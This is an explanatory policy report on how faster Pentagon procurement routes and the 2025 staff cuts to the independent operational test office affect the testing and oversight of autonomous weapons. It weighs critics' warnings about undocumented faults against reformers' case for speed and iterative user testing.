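# Does faster defense procurement weaken the testing of autonomous weapons?

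## How the Pentagon buys and tests autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon system can, once activated, select and engage targets without further human intervention. The United States Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which since September 2025 has also used the name Department of War) has separate rules for buying and testing such weapons. Since 2025 it has bought more weapons through fast buying routes and cut the staff of the independent office that oversees their operational tests. Critics warn that autonomous weapons will reach troops with faults nobody has recorded. Reformers reply that slow buying is the greater danger, and that frequent testing with users works better than one late examination. The extent to which speed weakens testing depends first on which testing requirements the fast routes lift under statute and written policy.

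### The tests and the test office

Developmental testing takes place while a weapon is being designed, and the program and its contractor run it to see whether the system meets its specifications. Operational testing comes later and has ordinary troops use the weapon under realistic combat conditions, to learn whether it works and whether they can keep it working. *Title 10* of the U.S. Code, which covers the armed forces, defines operational testing as a field test of effectiveness and suitability for use in combat by "typical military users". The difference matters a good deal for autonomous weapons because target-recognition software might score well against parked vehicles on a clear range, then fail when the same vehicles are under netting, an opponent is jamming the link and a tired operator misreads the display.

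Live-fire testing has a narrower scope. The U.S. Code requires survivability tests, in which testers fire munitions at the system, for major systems with features that protect their users. It also requires lethality tests, in which testers fire the weapon at realistic targets, for missiles and major munitions programs. An uncrewed drone would normally fall outside the survivability rule unless the Secretary of Defense designated it, but a drone bought as a missile would need the lethality test. The Secretary can waive either test by certifying to Congress that it would be unreasonably expensive and impractical.

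Congress created the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (the test office) in 1983 to oversee operational tests independently of the services that buy the weapons. The office now also oversees live-fire tests. Under *10 USC 139*, the President appoints the Director with the Senate's consent, and the Director may take views directly to the Secretary without anyone else's agreement. The Director may advise on developmental testing but may not be responsible for it. The statute also entitles the office to "sufficient professional staff" but doesn't set a number.

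The office's main powers apply to major defense acquisition programs, those above a cost threshold set in law. Under the U.S. Code, operational testing of such a program may not begin until the Director approves the test plan, including its funding, in writing. After testing, the Director must report to the Secretary and to Congress on whether the testing was adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. The contractor's employees may help conduct the required initial test only in roles they would also fill in combat, and simulation alone is not enough to meet the requirement. The program may not go beyond low-rate initial production, a small early run that supplies the units for testing, among other things, until the test is complete and Congress has the report.

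However, the law restricts mass production more closely than first use, a gap that predates the current reforms. The statute does not forbid the Pentagon from putting a weapon into operational use before the full-production decision. If the Pentagon decides to do so, the Director must report as soon as practicable after that decision.

The Director may also designate other programs for oversight, and these need the same plan approval and report to Congress. The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024) allows a program onto this oversight list if it might cross the cost threshold, is of high interest to Congress or the Pentagon, or provides a critical warfighting capability. Programs on the list must normally submit their test plans 30 days ahead. If testers cannot carry out an approved plan in full, the office must agree to the changes. For programs not on the list, each service's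 own operational test agency plans and runs the tests, and no outside office has to approve them.

### What each fast route lifts

Since January 2020 the Pentagon has sorted its programs into six routes. The traditional route, for major capabilities, moves a weapon through technology development, system development and production, with a formal milestone review between phases. Two of the fast routes in dispute, the middle tier of acquisition and the software acquisition pathway, are alternatives to the traditional one. An other transaction agreement (OTA) is a legal agreement with a supplier rather than a route. It falls outside most federal contracting rules, and a program on any route can use one.

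The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, examined other transaction agreements (OTAs) in *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025). OTAs are exempt from the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the standard rules for government contracts, so the parties negotiate terms from scratch. They appeal to companies new to defense work, which can avoid government-specific accounting systems and disputes over intellectual property. The Pentagon may use an OTA for a prototype only on certain conditions, such as significant participation by at least one nontraditional contractor or industry paying part of the cost. A contracting official called an agreements officer makes the award.

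An OTA does not by itself remove any testing requirement. The operational-testing statute covers programs based on their size or the Director's designation, the live-fire statute covers certain kinds of weapon, and neither makes an exception for a type of agreement. GAO likewise treats the program routes as separate from the contracting approach. An OTA affects testing less directly. A prototype can exist for years before it belongs to a major program, and until then the bar on full production does not apply. Because an OTA starts with no standard clauses, testers' access to the company's data also depends on the terms the agreements officer negotiates.

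Obligations under prototype and production OTAs rose from $1.8 billion in fiscal 2016 to over $18 billion in fiscal 2024. Of the 2024 total, over $16 billion went to prototypes and $2 billion to production. These figures don't show how many prototypes reach the troops, because a successful prototype may go into production under a standard contract, and the Pentagon does not systematically track how many have. When it tried to list by hand the standard contracts that followed successful prototypes in fiscal 2023, it came up with 48, but GAO found that only seven did. The Pentagon agreed to GAO's recommendation to fix the tracking, which GAO still lists as open.

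GAO also followed 18 weapon systems that used prototype OTAs. Ten had moved or planned to move to standard contracts before production, partly because officials wanted a better view of the contractor's costs. Two planned to use an authority that lets the winner of a prototype competition go into production without another competition, four had not settled on a path, and two satellite efforts planned to deliver everything through prototype agreements alone. The sample came from Army air defense, Army long-range artillery and missiles, and space programs, so the proportions may not hold for drones. GAO did not measure whether these projects did less testing. One case suggests that testing can still reveal faults in a fast project. While prototyping a longer-range howitzer under an OTA, on the middle tier, the Army found that the gun could not withstand repeated firing. It paused testing in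 December 2022 and canceled the effort the next year.

The middle tier lifts contracting rules and also requires fewer reviews than the traditional route. Rapid prototyping, one of its two forms, should demonstrate a capability in an operational environment within five years, and a service can field the result as an interim solution. Rapid fielding, the other form, is meant for fairly mature technology and should begin production within six months and finish fielding within five years. As on the other routes, the official with decision authority over the program approves its acquisition strategy. The Department of Defense's instruction still requires a program to have a test strategy and test plans before it formally enters the middle tier. If the program is on the oversight list, the test office must approve them by the end of the planning phase. Under the instruction, "critical" middle-tier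 programs are candidates for the list, but the Director judges which ones are critical.

In March 2025, the Pentagon made the software acquisition pathway its preferred route for buying software. The pathway replaces long requirements documents with streamlined ones and agreements with users. A program must deliver its first working release within a year of committing funds and new capabilities at least annually after that. For each operational release, the service's test agency chooses between a full initial operational test and a lighter operational assessment, depending on how critical the software is to the mission. The test office approves that choice for listed programs. Testers are also supposed to monitor development, including versions that nobody plans to deploy, but only "as resources allow". Some of these rules may change. According to an update to the recommendations in GAO's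 *Defense Software Acquisitions* (2023), the Pentagon has been rewriting the instruction that governs the pathway and planned to begin formal coordination by the last quarter of fiscal 2026.

### The extra rules for autonomy

The Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, partly fills the gap left by the oversight list. The Pentagon ordered a rewrite in 2026, but both sides' arguments refer to the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09* (2023). Its testing section applies to weapons on and off the oversight list, however they are bought. Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must undergo realistic developmental and operational testing that gives sufficient confidence they will work against an adversary who adapts and takes countermeasures. A weapon must also complete its engagements within the time and area the commander intended, or else break off or ask the operator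 for more input.

The directive also requires systems to be robust enough to minimize the probability and consequences of failure. This standard is softer than it sounds, because the glossary defines "minimizing" as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting mission objectives, and the directive gives no failure rate. The under secretary for research and engineering oversees the setting of minimum thresholds.

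Testing continues after the weapon enters service. Any later change must be tested to confirm that critical safety features still work. If the change creates a new operating state (a condition or mode the system can be in), that state needs tailored tests, and changes to how the system moves between states may require another operational test of the whole weapon. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) gives machine learning as an example of what could alter an operating state. However, these state-specific tests take place "as directed by" the test office, and an office with too few people to follow a weapon's software updates would have trouble directing them.

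Before formal development begins, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon. They must confirm, among other things, that adequate test plans exist. The weapon needs a second review before fielding, in which the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the research under secretary and the reviewers examine the test results. Several categories are exempt, including supervised systems that target only equipment and defend staffed bases or crewed ships against sudden or massed attacks. The 2023 text added an exemption for supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense, a trade news site, that almost any weapon on a drone in enemy territory could count as defending the drone.

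It is unclear how often the Pentagon has used the senior review. A Pentagon spokesperson told the same outlet in 2019 that no weapon had yet had to undergo it, and officials later declined to discuss specific weapons. The directive's review does not cover early science and technology work, including field experiments. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver clause covers the senior approvals but not the testing section, so on paper a weapon that receives a waiver must still undergo the required tests. A law for fiscal 2026 now requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver, according to the Congressional Research Service.

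Guidance on how to test is more recent. The Department of Defense's *DTE of AS Guidebook* (2025) covers developmental testing, and its *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) covers operational and live-fire testing. The manual requires testers to hold back an independent set of test data that shares no examples with the training data and that the developers never see. Otherwise, a model that had only memorized its training images could pass. Testers must also characterize emergent behavior (actions that nobody programmed and that arise from the parts working together) and try attacks such as data poisoning. The program manager must set the criteria that will trigger new testing after fielding. The manual appears to still be in force, because the Department of War's *DoW Manuals & Publications*, an official list with entries as late as July 10, 2026, includes it with no change or cancellation.

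The manual's weakness is its limited scope. It concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labeled examples, and explicitly excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI until test procedures for them mature. A drone that learned to maneuver or choose tactics by trial and reward would still fall under Directive 3000.09, but its testers would have no manual for testing those learned behaviors.

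### One drone by two routes

Suppose the Army wants an attack drone that searches an area after launch and strikes vehicles it classifies as enemy armor, with no further input from its operator. The drone is an offensive weapon, so none of the exemptions from senior review applies.

As a major program, the drone passes the senior review before it enters formal development. Developmental tests follow, and then a low-rate production run supplies as many drones as the Director decides the operational test needs. Soldiers fly them under a plan approved by the test office. If the drone counts as a missile or a major munition, it also undergoes lethality tests. The Army cannot move to full production until Congress has received the Director's report.

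The same drone could instead begin as a prototype under an OTA. An agreements officer would sign with a start-up, which would demonstrate the drone in field experiments that need no approval from the test office or the senior reviewers. The Army would then bring the drone into the middle tier for rapid prototyping. The Army used this combination in 2023, when it put a new air-defense missile on the middle tier with two OTAs. It planned to field the missile to two platoons by March 2028 before moving to the major-capability route for production. The approvals for the drone compare as follows.

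| Step | As a major program | As an OTA prototype entering the middle tier |
|---|---|---|
| Early experiments | The program and its contractor arrange them | The Army and the company arrange them under the agreement |
| Developmental test strategy | The under secretary for research and engineering approves it for top-category programs under developmental oversight, and otherwise advises | The Army settles it; the under secretary advises if the program is under developmental oversight |
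| Start of formal development | The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman, check the test plans | The same three officials |
| Entry to the middle tier | Does not arise | The test office approves the test strategy and plans if the drone is on the oversight list; otherwise the Army does |
| Operational test, and live-fire test if due | The test office approves the plans | The test office if the drone is on the list; otherwise the Army |
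| Fielding | The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman, check the test results | The same three officials |
| Retests after a change of operating state | The test office directs them | The test office directs them |

On paper, the senior reviewers must review both the major program and the prototype, because the directive counts any release for operational use as fielding. The test office has authority over the major program because of the program's cost, but it has authority over the prototype drone only if the Director notices it and puts it on the list, perhaps while the project is still small. Otherwise, the Army can write the operational test plan, run the test and judge the result itself, and the statute requires no independent report to Congress unless the drone later becomes a major program.

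## The case that speed is weakening the tests

The Director's chance of noticing a small drone project early enough to list it depends partly on the size of the test office's staff. The office keeps its legal powers, but critics of the Pentagon's reforms argue that since May 2025 it has lacked the staff to use them, while more weapons move to procurement routes where its involvement is optional.

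### The May 2025 memo

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the cuts on May 27, 2025, in the memo *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025). He wrote that an internal review had found functions in the office that were redundant or not required by law, and that these affected the Pentagon's ability to deploy the best systems quickly. He told the office to stop any such work and do the rest with 30 civilians and 15 military personnel. Only one of the civilians could belong to the Senior Executive Service, the top tier of career officials. Hegseth put the office's existing senior executives on leave and appointed Carroll Quade, the Navy's deputy for test and evaluation, to perform the Director's duties.

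Contracting officers had seven days to end all contractor support. The office could ask for contractors again after 60 days, subject to review by the Deputy Secretary. Hegseth expected the changes to save more than $300 million a year. Salaries for about 100 civilians could make up only a small part of that, so most of the savings had to come from contracts and other spending.

In a letter of August 12, 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats on the armed services committees, said Congress had not seen the analysis behind the memo (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). They asked Hegseth who calculated the saving and how. A year earlier the Pentagon had told Warren that the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting team, took part in the internal review.

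Some critics suspect another motive for the cuts. Citing unnamed sources, Albon (2025) reported in *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon* that the decision was at least partly triggered by the plans of the Pentagon's test office (DOT&E) to oversee testing of Golden Dome, a missile defense program. The program remained under oversight after the cuts, and is on the September 30, 2025, oversight list in DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026).

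### How many people the office lost

A year later, GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reported that the office had lost much of its capacity to oversee tests, including many of its action officers, the staff who follow individual weapons. The office had 126 authorized civilian posts before the memo, of which 106 were filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Hegseth cut the total to 30. It had risen to 45 by September 2025, Military Times (2026) reported, and was still 45 the following January.

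Press reports from 2025 give different numbers. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* (2025) reported a cut from about 94 staff to 46. The magazine included military personnel, whereas GAO counted authorized civilian posts, including vacant ones. The magazine also seems to have added the one senior executive to Hegseth's limit of 30 civilians, which already included that person. These differences don't fully explain the gap, because the magazine's 94 people, even with the military included, is fewer than GAO's 106 civilians. GAO worked from the office's own data and judged them reliable, so its figures are the better guide.

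The partial recovery was uneven. GAO gives these totals for authorized civilian posts:

| Unit | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Cyber and space regained more than half of the posts they had lost, while land warfare, the largest unit before the memo, regained only one. The May 2025 column adds up to only 89 posts. The other 37 probably include those in units the reorganization abolished.

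### A shorter oversight list

The oversight list shrank along with the staff. It held between 237 and 266 programs in each fiscal year from 2021 to 2024, then fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), reports a fall from 251 to 152. POGO counted only the programs marked for operational testing, while GAO's total also includes programs that the office oversees only for live-fire testing.

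Each person had more work even after the list was shortened. In fiscal 2024 there were 265 programs and 126 posts, or about two programs per post. With 173 programs and 45 posts, the ratio is nearly four. This is a rough measure because the posts include administrative staff but exclude military personnel and contractors.

However, the drop of 92 programs overstates how much scrutiny was lost. GAO found that some programs left the list because they had finished testing, others because the Pentagon had canceled or merged them, and others because the office decided that oversight was no longer necessary. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Testing Shows Progress on Key Air Force Missiles and Bombs* describes one removal that seems harmless. The office dropped the Massive Ordnance Penetrator, a 30,000-pound bomb, after the Air Force used 14 of them against Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 and they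 worked as intended. It is unclear how many of the 92 removals were similar. Warren and Norcross asked Hegseth what part the staff cuts played in the removals, and whether the services or defense companies helped choose which programs to remove.

POGO's main example, the Army's new XM7 infantry rifle, is harder to dismiss. In August 2025 the office stopped overseeing the rifle's operational tests and kept only live-fire oversight. Its previous annual report had found that the rifle, with its computerized sight, was unlikely to complete a 72-hour mission without a critical failure. POGO compares the XM7 with the M16, which jammed in Vietnam and whose failures helped persuade Congress to create the office. The comparison shows what is at stake, but not that the XM7 will fail in the same way. It matters more that POGO knew about the reliability problem because the office had published it. If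 a similar problem appears in later operational tests, the Army will not have to show it to an outside overseer.

The XM7 is a rapid-fielding effort, and the office oversees few of the efforts on the fast routes. As of February 2026 its list included 15 of roughly 110 active middle-tier efforts, according to Military Times, although Congress had given the office $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of them. The services therefore approve their own operational test plans for most middle-tier efforts. Without an earlier count, it is unclear whether oversight has declined, or whether the other 95 or so efforts include weapons that needed it.

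### How a fault could go unrecorded

GAO's central warning is that the cuts raise the risk of weapons reaching troops with "undocumented" operational shortfalls. Commanders can still use a weapon with a documented fault by planning around it, but troops discover an undocumented fault in combat.

Faster procurement could weaken testing most directly by adding to the workload of the action officers who review test plans. Action officers told GAO that they had taken on more programs, programs in fields they did not know, or both, and pointed in particular to gaps in electronic warfare. Suppose an officer with no background in jamming approves an attack drone's test plan that calls for a jammer much weaker than the enemy's. The drone then passes, and the report doesn't cover how it behaves when a stronger signal cuts its link or confuses its navigation.

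Losing access to data can have a similar effect. The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a nonprofit research center, manages the Pentagon's raw test data for the office. When its contract work stopped, action officers lost access to the data for about two months, while many of them were taking over programs from departed colleagues. They also had less secure workspace for classified programs. Access to the data was later restored, but the office still relies on a contractor's repository.

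The office's deputy directors also rank lower than they used to. They were senior executives, roughly equal to a two-star general when they dealt with the services. The new deputies are action officers from the grade just below, who have no supervisory rank and do the job on top of their existing one. Military Times reported that the current director is trying to turn these into senior supervisory posts. A program manager who is short of time and money has a strong reason to resist another month of tests, and a lower-ranking official will find it harder to insist on it.

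Finally, GAO reported that action officers worried the services could use the middle tier and other rapid prototyping to avoid operational and live-fire tests, but it did not identify a program that had done so. One of GAO's questions for Congress is whether the law should explicitly require the office to oversee middle-tier programs.

The evidence for these mechanisms comes largely from interviews with the office's own staff, who know the work best but also have an interest in a larger office. GAO did not compare test plans from before and after the cuts to see whether they had become weaker. It also did not confirm any case of a weapon reaching troops with a fault that the reduced office had missed. The lack of confirmed cases is weak reassurance so soon after the cuts, because an unrecorded fault is hard to find until the weapon fails.

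The office's results for fiscal 2025 are mixed evidence. It approved 87 test plans and 28 broader test strategies, and it rejected one of each because the programs lacked the resources to check their simulations properly. It judged testing adequate in 16 of 26 evaluations, a share similar to that of the previous nine years. But about eight months of that fiscal year came before the memo, so these figures are weak evidence of how the smaller office performs.

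The office's evaluation reports are more useful as evidence about early fielding. In 10 of 28 reports, the office could not fully judge the weapon because early fielding and early operational testing had produced too little data. It also listed the lack of operational testing before early fielding as one cause of inadequate tests. Of the 11 systems whose effectiveness it could judge, it found only 4 (36 percent) effective, compared with 53 percent over the previous nine years. Eleven systems are too few to establish a trend, but the results suggest that operational tests still uncover serious problems.

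### What former officials fear

Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the cuts "reckless and damaging" and said that a "skeleton crew" could not provide adequate oversight. Greg Zacharias, the office's chief scientist from 2018 to 2021, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the office would "unquestionably fail" at its mission. He estimated that the Pentagon was losing about 250 expert testers, a number that evidently includes contractors. He sees the office's value in checking that tests are well designed and properly carried out, and that the data support the conclusions.

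William LaPlante, who ran Pentagon acquisition under President Biden, doubted that the Air Force's own test center had the clout to get a problem fixed. He called the test office, which reports to Congress, "the hammer" that keeps the services thorough. Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, also valued the office as an honest broker, but he called it burdensome and said that its scope had grown over the years, so that "scaling it back might make some sense". He did not, however, endorse the cut that Hegseth made.

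### Where autonomous weapons fit in

The reorganization eliminated two units outright, including the directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies, which had sponsored research on how to test systems that learn or act on their own. GAO did not single out autonomous weapons, but the loss of this directorate is the best reason to think the cuts affect them in particular. *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Evolving Systems* (Freeman and Kerr, 2024) brought together work that seven research organizations did for the directorate. IDA also supported it through the *Strategic Initiatives, Policy, and Emerging Technologies* portfolio, which covered methods, guidance and training for testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

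A memo aimed at non-statutory functions would put much of this work at risk. Zacharias acknowledged that the office performed many "unstated functions", including outreach on new testing technologies, and said that the services did not have the manpower to take this on. The office's 2024 manual on testing autonomous systems had left reinforcement learning and generative AI for later, and within six months of its release Hegseth ordered the reorganization that closed the unit sponsoring such research. Some work has continued. The office completed a report for the Senate on testing the survivability of AI systems in fiscal 2025, and it plans to revise its manuals and study where workforce cuts have left gaps in expertise.

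Several uncrewed systems remained on the oversight list at the end of September 2025, among them an extra-large undersea vehicle, a small surface vessel, the MQ-25 carrier-based refueling drone, and the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, which are meant to fly alongside crewed fighters. An uncrewed system is not necessarily an autonomous weapon, and the list does not show which of these could select and engage targets without a person.

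The Army's air-launched effects, small drones that an aircraft releases in flight, have an entry in the fiscal 2025 annual report but are no longer on the list. The list also doesn't include any loitering munitions, drones that circle an area before diving on a target. Some of these weapons may never have been on the list, so their absence doesn't prove that the office dropped them. But as long as they are off it, their operational tests have no outside oversight.

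### The missing reports

DOT&E cannot veto a weapon's use in combat, so much of its influence comes from what it tells Congress and the public. On July 26, 2026, its *Publications* page still linked to every annual report since 2000 and to a public oversight list from May. By August 9, the menu of reports was gone, and the *T&E Oversight List* (2026) page offered the list only to holders of a Common Access Card, the Pentagon's identity card. According to POGO, the report links were removed on July 30.

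The Pentagon cited operational security. According to Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?*, the Pentagon argued that adversaries could use AI to combine scattered unclassified details into profiles of American weaknesses. Warren and Norcross wrote in their August letter that the reports had all been unclassified and that it was unclear what justification, if any, the Pentagon had for withholding them. They asked Hegseth what analysis the decision was based on, and urged him to restore the reports and reverse the staff cuts. The law requires the Director to give Congress an unclassified version of the annual report with no restrictions on sharing, and POGO pointed to a second statute that requires the Pentagon to post such reports on a public website.

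Removing the links did little to keep the old reports from an adversary. POGO could still open the files at their direct addresses on August 17, and it has published its own archive. A defense official would not tell Responsible Statecraft whether future reports would appear only on a restricted network. Because the oversight list is now restricted, people outside the Pentagon can no longer check the current version to see whether an autonomous weapon's tests have independent oversight.

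## The case for buying faster and testing differently

Defenders of the reforms first argue that troops are worse off while they wait for new weapons. Major programs are now expected to take more than 12 years to deliver a first capability, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026). GAO had put the average at 10 years in 2019, shortly before the Pentagon reorganized its buying routes to speed them up.

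Every month of delay keeps troops on older equipment and adds to the cost of maintaining it. The Pentagon still pays to keep 40- and 50-year-old tanker aircraft flying, partly because their replacement is late. Waiting doesn't guarantee a result either. In April 2026 the Space Force canceled a ground control system for GPS satellites after more than 13 years of development and over $7 billion. Without it, some satellites in orbit can't fully use their most advanced features. GAO blames such failures on weak business cases and on a budget process that rewards programs for committing money early.

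An essay from the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, argues that the balance of risks has changed. While the United States had an unchallenged technological lead, the worst risks in procurement were overspending or moving faster than the services could absorb. Now that China is producing missiles, ships and drones rapidly, falling behind is a far greater risk, according to the essay.

The 12-year figure covers the Pentagon's most expensive programs, so it is poor evidence of how long a small drone program takes. For drones, Hegseth instead compared output, writing in the Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026) that adversaries together produce millions of unmanned systems a year, while the United States has been slow to field them at scale.

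### The 2025 reforms

Hegseth began with software. His March 2025 order made the software pathway the preferred way to acquire software for both weapons and business systems. According to the law firm Steptoe, the thinking behind such changes is that layers of approval designed to ensure quality are poorly suited to technologies like AI, which developers constantly update.

A wider overhaul followed on November 7, 2025. In a speech reported by Breaking Defense (2025), Hegseth said the Pentagon wanted to "increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". In other words, he would accept more programs that disappoint or waste money if troops got useful weapons sooner. He was also open to buying an "85% solution" and improving it over time. This trade makes sense if the missing 15 percent is something troops can do without for a while, such as extra range, but if it is the drone's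 target recognition, the troops who use the drone carry the risk.

The accompanying memo called for a move from "a culture of compliance to one of speed and execution", as quoted by Morrison Foerster (2025), another law firm. According to GAO, the memo directs the department to modernize test infrastructure, adopt an adaptable test approach, streamline test requirements and reduce test oversight. Congress moved in a similar direction with its fiscal 2026 defense law, which created positions for executives who each manage a portfolio of weapons and requires them to develop those weapons in repeated cycles.

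The overhaul has defenders outside the Pentagon. Senator Roger Wicker, chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, praised Hegseth for opening procurement to commercial products and new companies (Office of Senator Roger Wicker, *Chairman Wicker Issues Statement on Secretary Hegseth’s Acquisition Reform Speech*, 2025). Defense One (2025) quoted Steve Blank, a co-founder of a national security innovation center at Stanford, who said that the department had "shot the accountants and opted for speed". He expected the big contractors to resist.

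The newsletter article *Unleashing the Warfighting Acquisition System* argues for giving acquisition leaders more power and holding them accountable for the results. On this view, one manager who answers for a failure is a better safeguard than a series of offices that can each delay a program without answering for the delay. The writers disclose that they helped shape some of the reforms.

### One manager for unmanned systems

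Hegseth applied this idea to drones in the memo he signed on June 29, 2026. The memo created a portfolio manager for unmanned systems, who reports to the Deputy Secretary and directs development, buying and fielding across the services. The portfolio includes smaller drones, most uncrewed vessels, ground robots, counter-drone weapons, and software for autonomy and swarming, but not current major programs.

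The manager has broad authority over testing. With support from the services, the manager decides when a system is ready for mass production and oversees its operational tests. The manager also sets safety certification standards for the portfolio and can halt the fielding of any system, as far as the law allows. The Deputy Secretary must receive a quarterly update on operational test outcomes.

The new manager could fill a gap for drones that are not on the oversight list, because the manager works outside the military services and can stop a weapon from reaching troops, which the test office cannot do. Hegseth also exempted jobs in the portfolio from hiring freezes and staff cuts, a year after he shrank the test office.

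However, the manager is less independent than the test office, because the official responsible for fielding drones quickly also sets their safety standards, oversees their tests and decides whether they are ready. The memo's message to other parts of the department is that "speed of execution is paramount". The memo doesn't mention the test office or require any report to Congress on test results. The Director can still put one of these drones on the oversight list, because a memo cannot override a statute, but the manager has no duty under the memo to propose it.

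The arrangement may soon change again. In September 2026 Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one headquarters. Planners want to discuss the command's acquisition powers with Congress by the end of 2026 and have it operating by October 1, 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). It is unclear who would then oversee the tests.

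### Faster approval of counter-drone weapons

Hegseth next tried to shorten the time officials take to approve weapons for shooting down or disabling drones. Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* that a memo of September 28, 2026, requires them to treat delay as an operational risk. A counter-drone task force, JIATF-401, keeps a shared store of technical data, hazard assessments and approved safety measures.

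*Pentagon Orders Faster Counter-Drone Approvals to Defend US Airspace* (2026) reports that the memo bars the services from repeating a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. Officials should reuse relevant test data and earlier approvals, and grant interim or conditional approval when testing indicates that the risk is low or manageable. Legal reviews should generally take no more than 10 days once the reviewers have the information they need. If an official has not acted on a request within 30 days, the requester notifies Hegseth's office. The memo does not authorize anyone to break the law or compromise safety.

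In a corrected copy of his counter-drone guidance issued on November 5, Hegseth told officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force, according to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026). The listed corrections concern which lawyers coordinate the reviews, so the safety rules appear to be unchanged.

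There is a good argument for these rules. Once one base has put a system through a full safety review, a second base with the same system and the same threat learns little by repeating it. Approval systems also tend to make officials too cautious, because they may face an inquiry for approving a dangerous weapon but rarely for delaying a useful one. Recording the risk of inaction makes mistaken delays visible.

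Whether an autonomous weapon gets another safety review after an update can depend on what counts as a material change. A company could retrain the weapon's target-recognition software without changing its hardware or mission, and the weapon might then fire at different objects. If reviewers treat the updated weapon as the same configuration, nobody repeats the safety review. Directive 3000.09 still requires testing after such a change, but it exempts many supervised weapons that defend staffed bases from senior review, so the safety review matters more for them.

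### The argument for short test cycles

Much of an autonomous weapon's behavior depends on software that its maker keeps changing after the hardware design has settled. Suppose a company updates a drone's target-recognition software every two weeks, and the Army needs six months to plan, run and report on an operational test. By the time commanders read the report, the company has released 13 newer versions. The report may describe faults the company has already fixed, and will miss any that later updates introduced.

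Late testing also makes faults more expensive to fix. The Army produced nearly 10,000 augmented-reality headsets in two versions that fell short of soldiers' needs, and GAO reports that they will go into storage. The Army developed the headsets on the middle tier, which is a fast route, so a fast route does not prevent this by itself.

Reformers therefore want troops to try a weapon while its design can still change. The developer first builds a minimum viable product, a version with just enough features to be worth using. Soldiers try it under field conditions, the developer fixes the problems they find, and soldiers try it again. If a soldier misreads a warning on the display in the second month, the fix might take a few hours of coding. Testers can also reuse the data from each round, which may make the final operational test smaller.

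The current system often wastes this kind of information. Officials at the Air Force's test center told GAO that, in the past, programs usually received test findings only after someone had signed the final report. Faults therefore went uncorrected longer than necessary.

The Pentagon has begun to combine faster buying with user trials. Everstine reported in *DOD Memo Calls for Fast UAS Procurement, Increased Testing* that Hegseth's July 2025 memo on small drones sought to cut procurement rules and expand the ability to test. West (2026) told the Senate Armed Services Committee that one program intends to buy more than 200,000 drones by January 2028. The program invited 25 vendors to a first round at Fort Benning in February 2026, where military operators would fly and evaluate their drones. Over four rounds, it aims to buy more drones at lower prices while raising their performance.

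A member of the counter-drone task force told the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point that the 72-hour or seven-day cycles people describe in Ukraine are changes in how troops use their equipment, including their tactics and radio frequencies, rather than new technology every week. Such rapid changes still support frequent testing, but the tests would need to cover new enemy tactics as well as new software.

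### How far the testing rules have caught up

In December 2025 GAO published a review of whether the Pentagon's policies support this way of testing. It used four practices of leading companies as its standard:

- Testers help shape the acquisition strategy from the start.
- Testing happens in repeated rounds that combine developmental and operational tests.
- Testers have access to the company's digital twin, a virtual copy of the product, and its digital thread, a shared record of data from designers, testers, manufacturers and users.
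- Test plans include an agreement on how users will give feedback throughout.

The software pathway reflects some of these practices, but the middle tier and the route for major programs, which account for most weapons spending, largely do not.

| Practice | Software pathway | Middle tier | Major programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers help shape the acquisition strategy | In both developmental and operational test policy | In both | In operational test policy only |
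| Repeated rounds of testing | Required | Required only for cybersecurity | Required only for cybersecurity |
| Digital twins in developmental tests | Some programs must consider them | No requirement | No requirement |
| Continuing feedback from users | Acquisition policy requires user agreements | No similar requirement | No similar requirement |

The middle-tier column is a problem for the reformers' argument because a drone on that route can move quickly without any general requirement to test it in repeated rounds or keep asking users about it. GAO also found no evidence that the eight programs it examined had used the four practices. Officials from nearly half of the programs said they had not consulted testers while writing their acquisition strategies. In some cases, the Air Force then needed an extra year to negotiate for the contractor's data and models.

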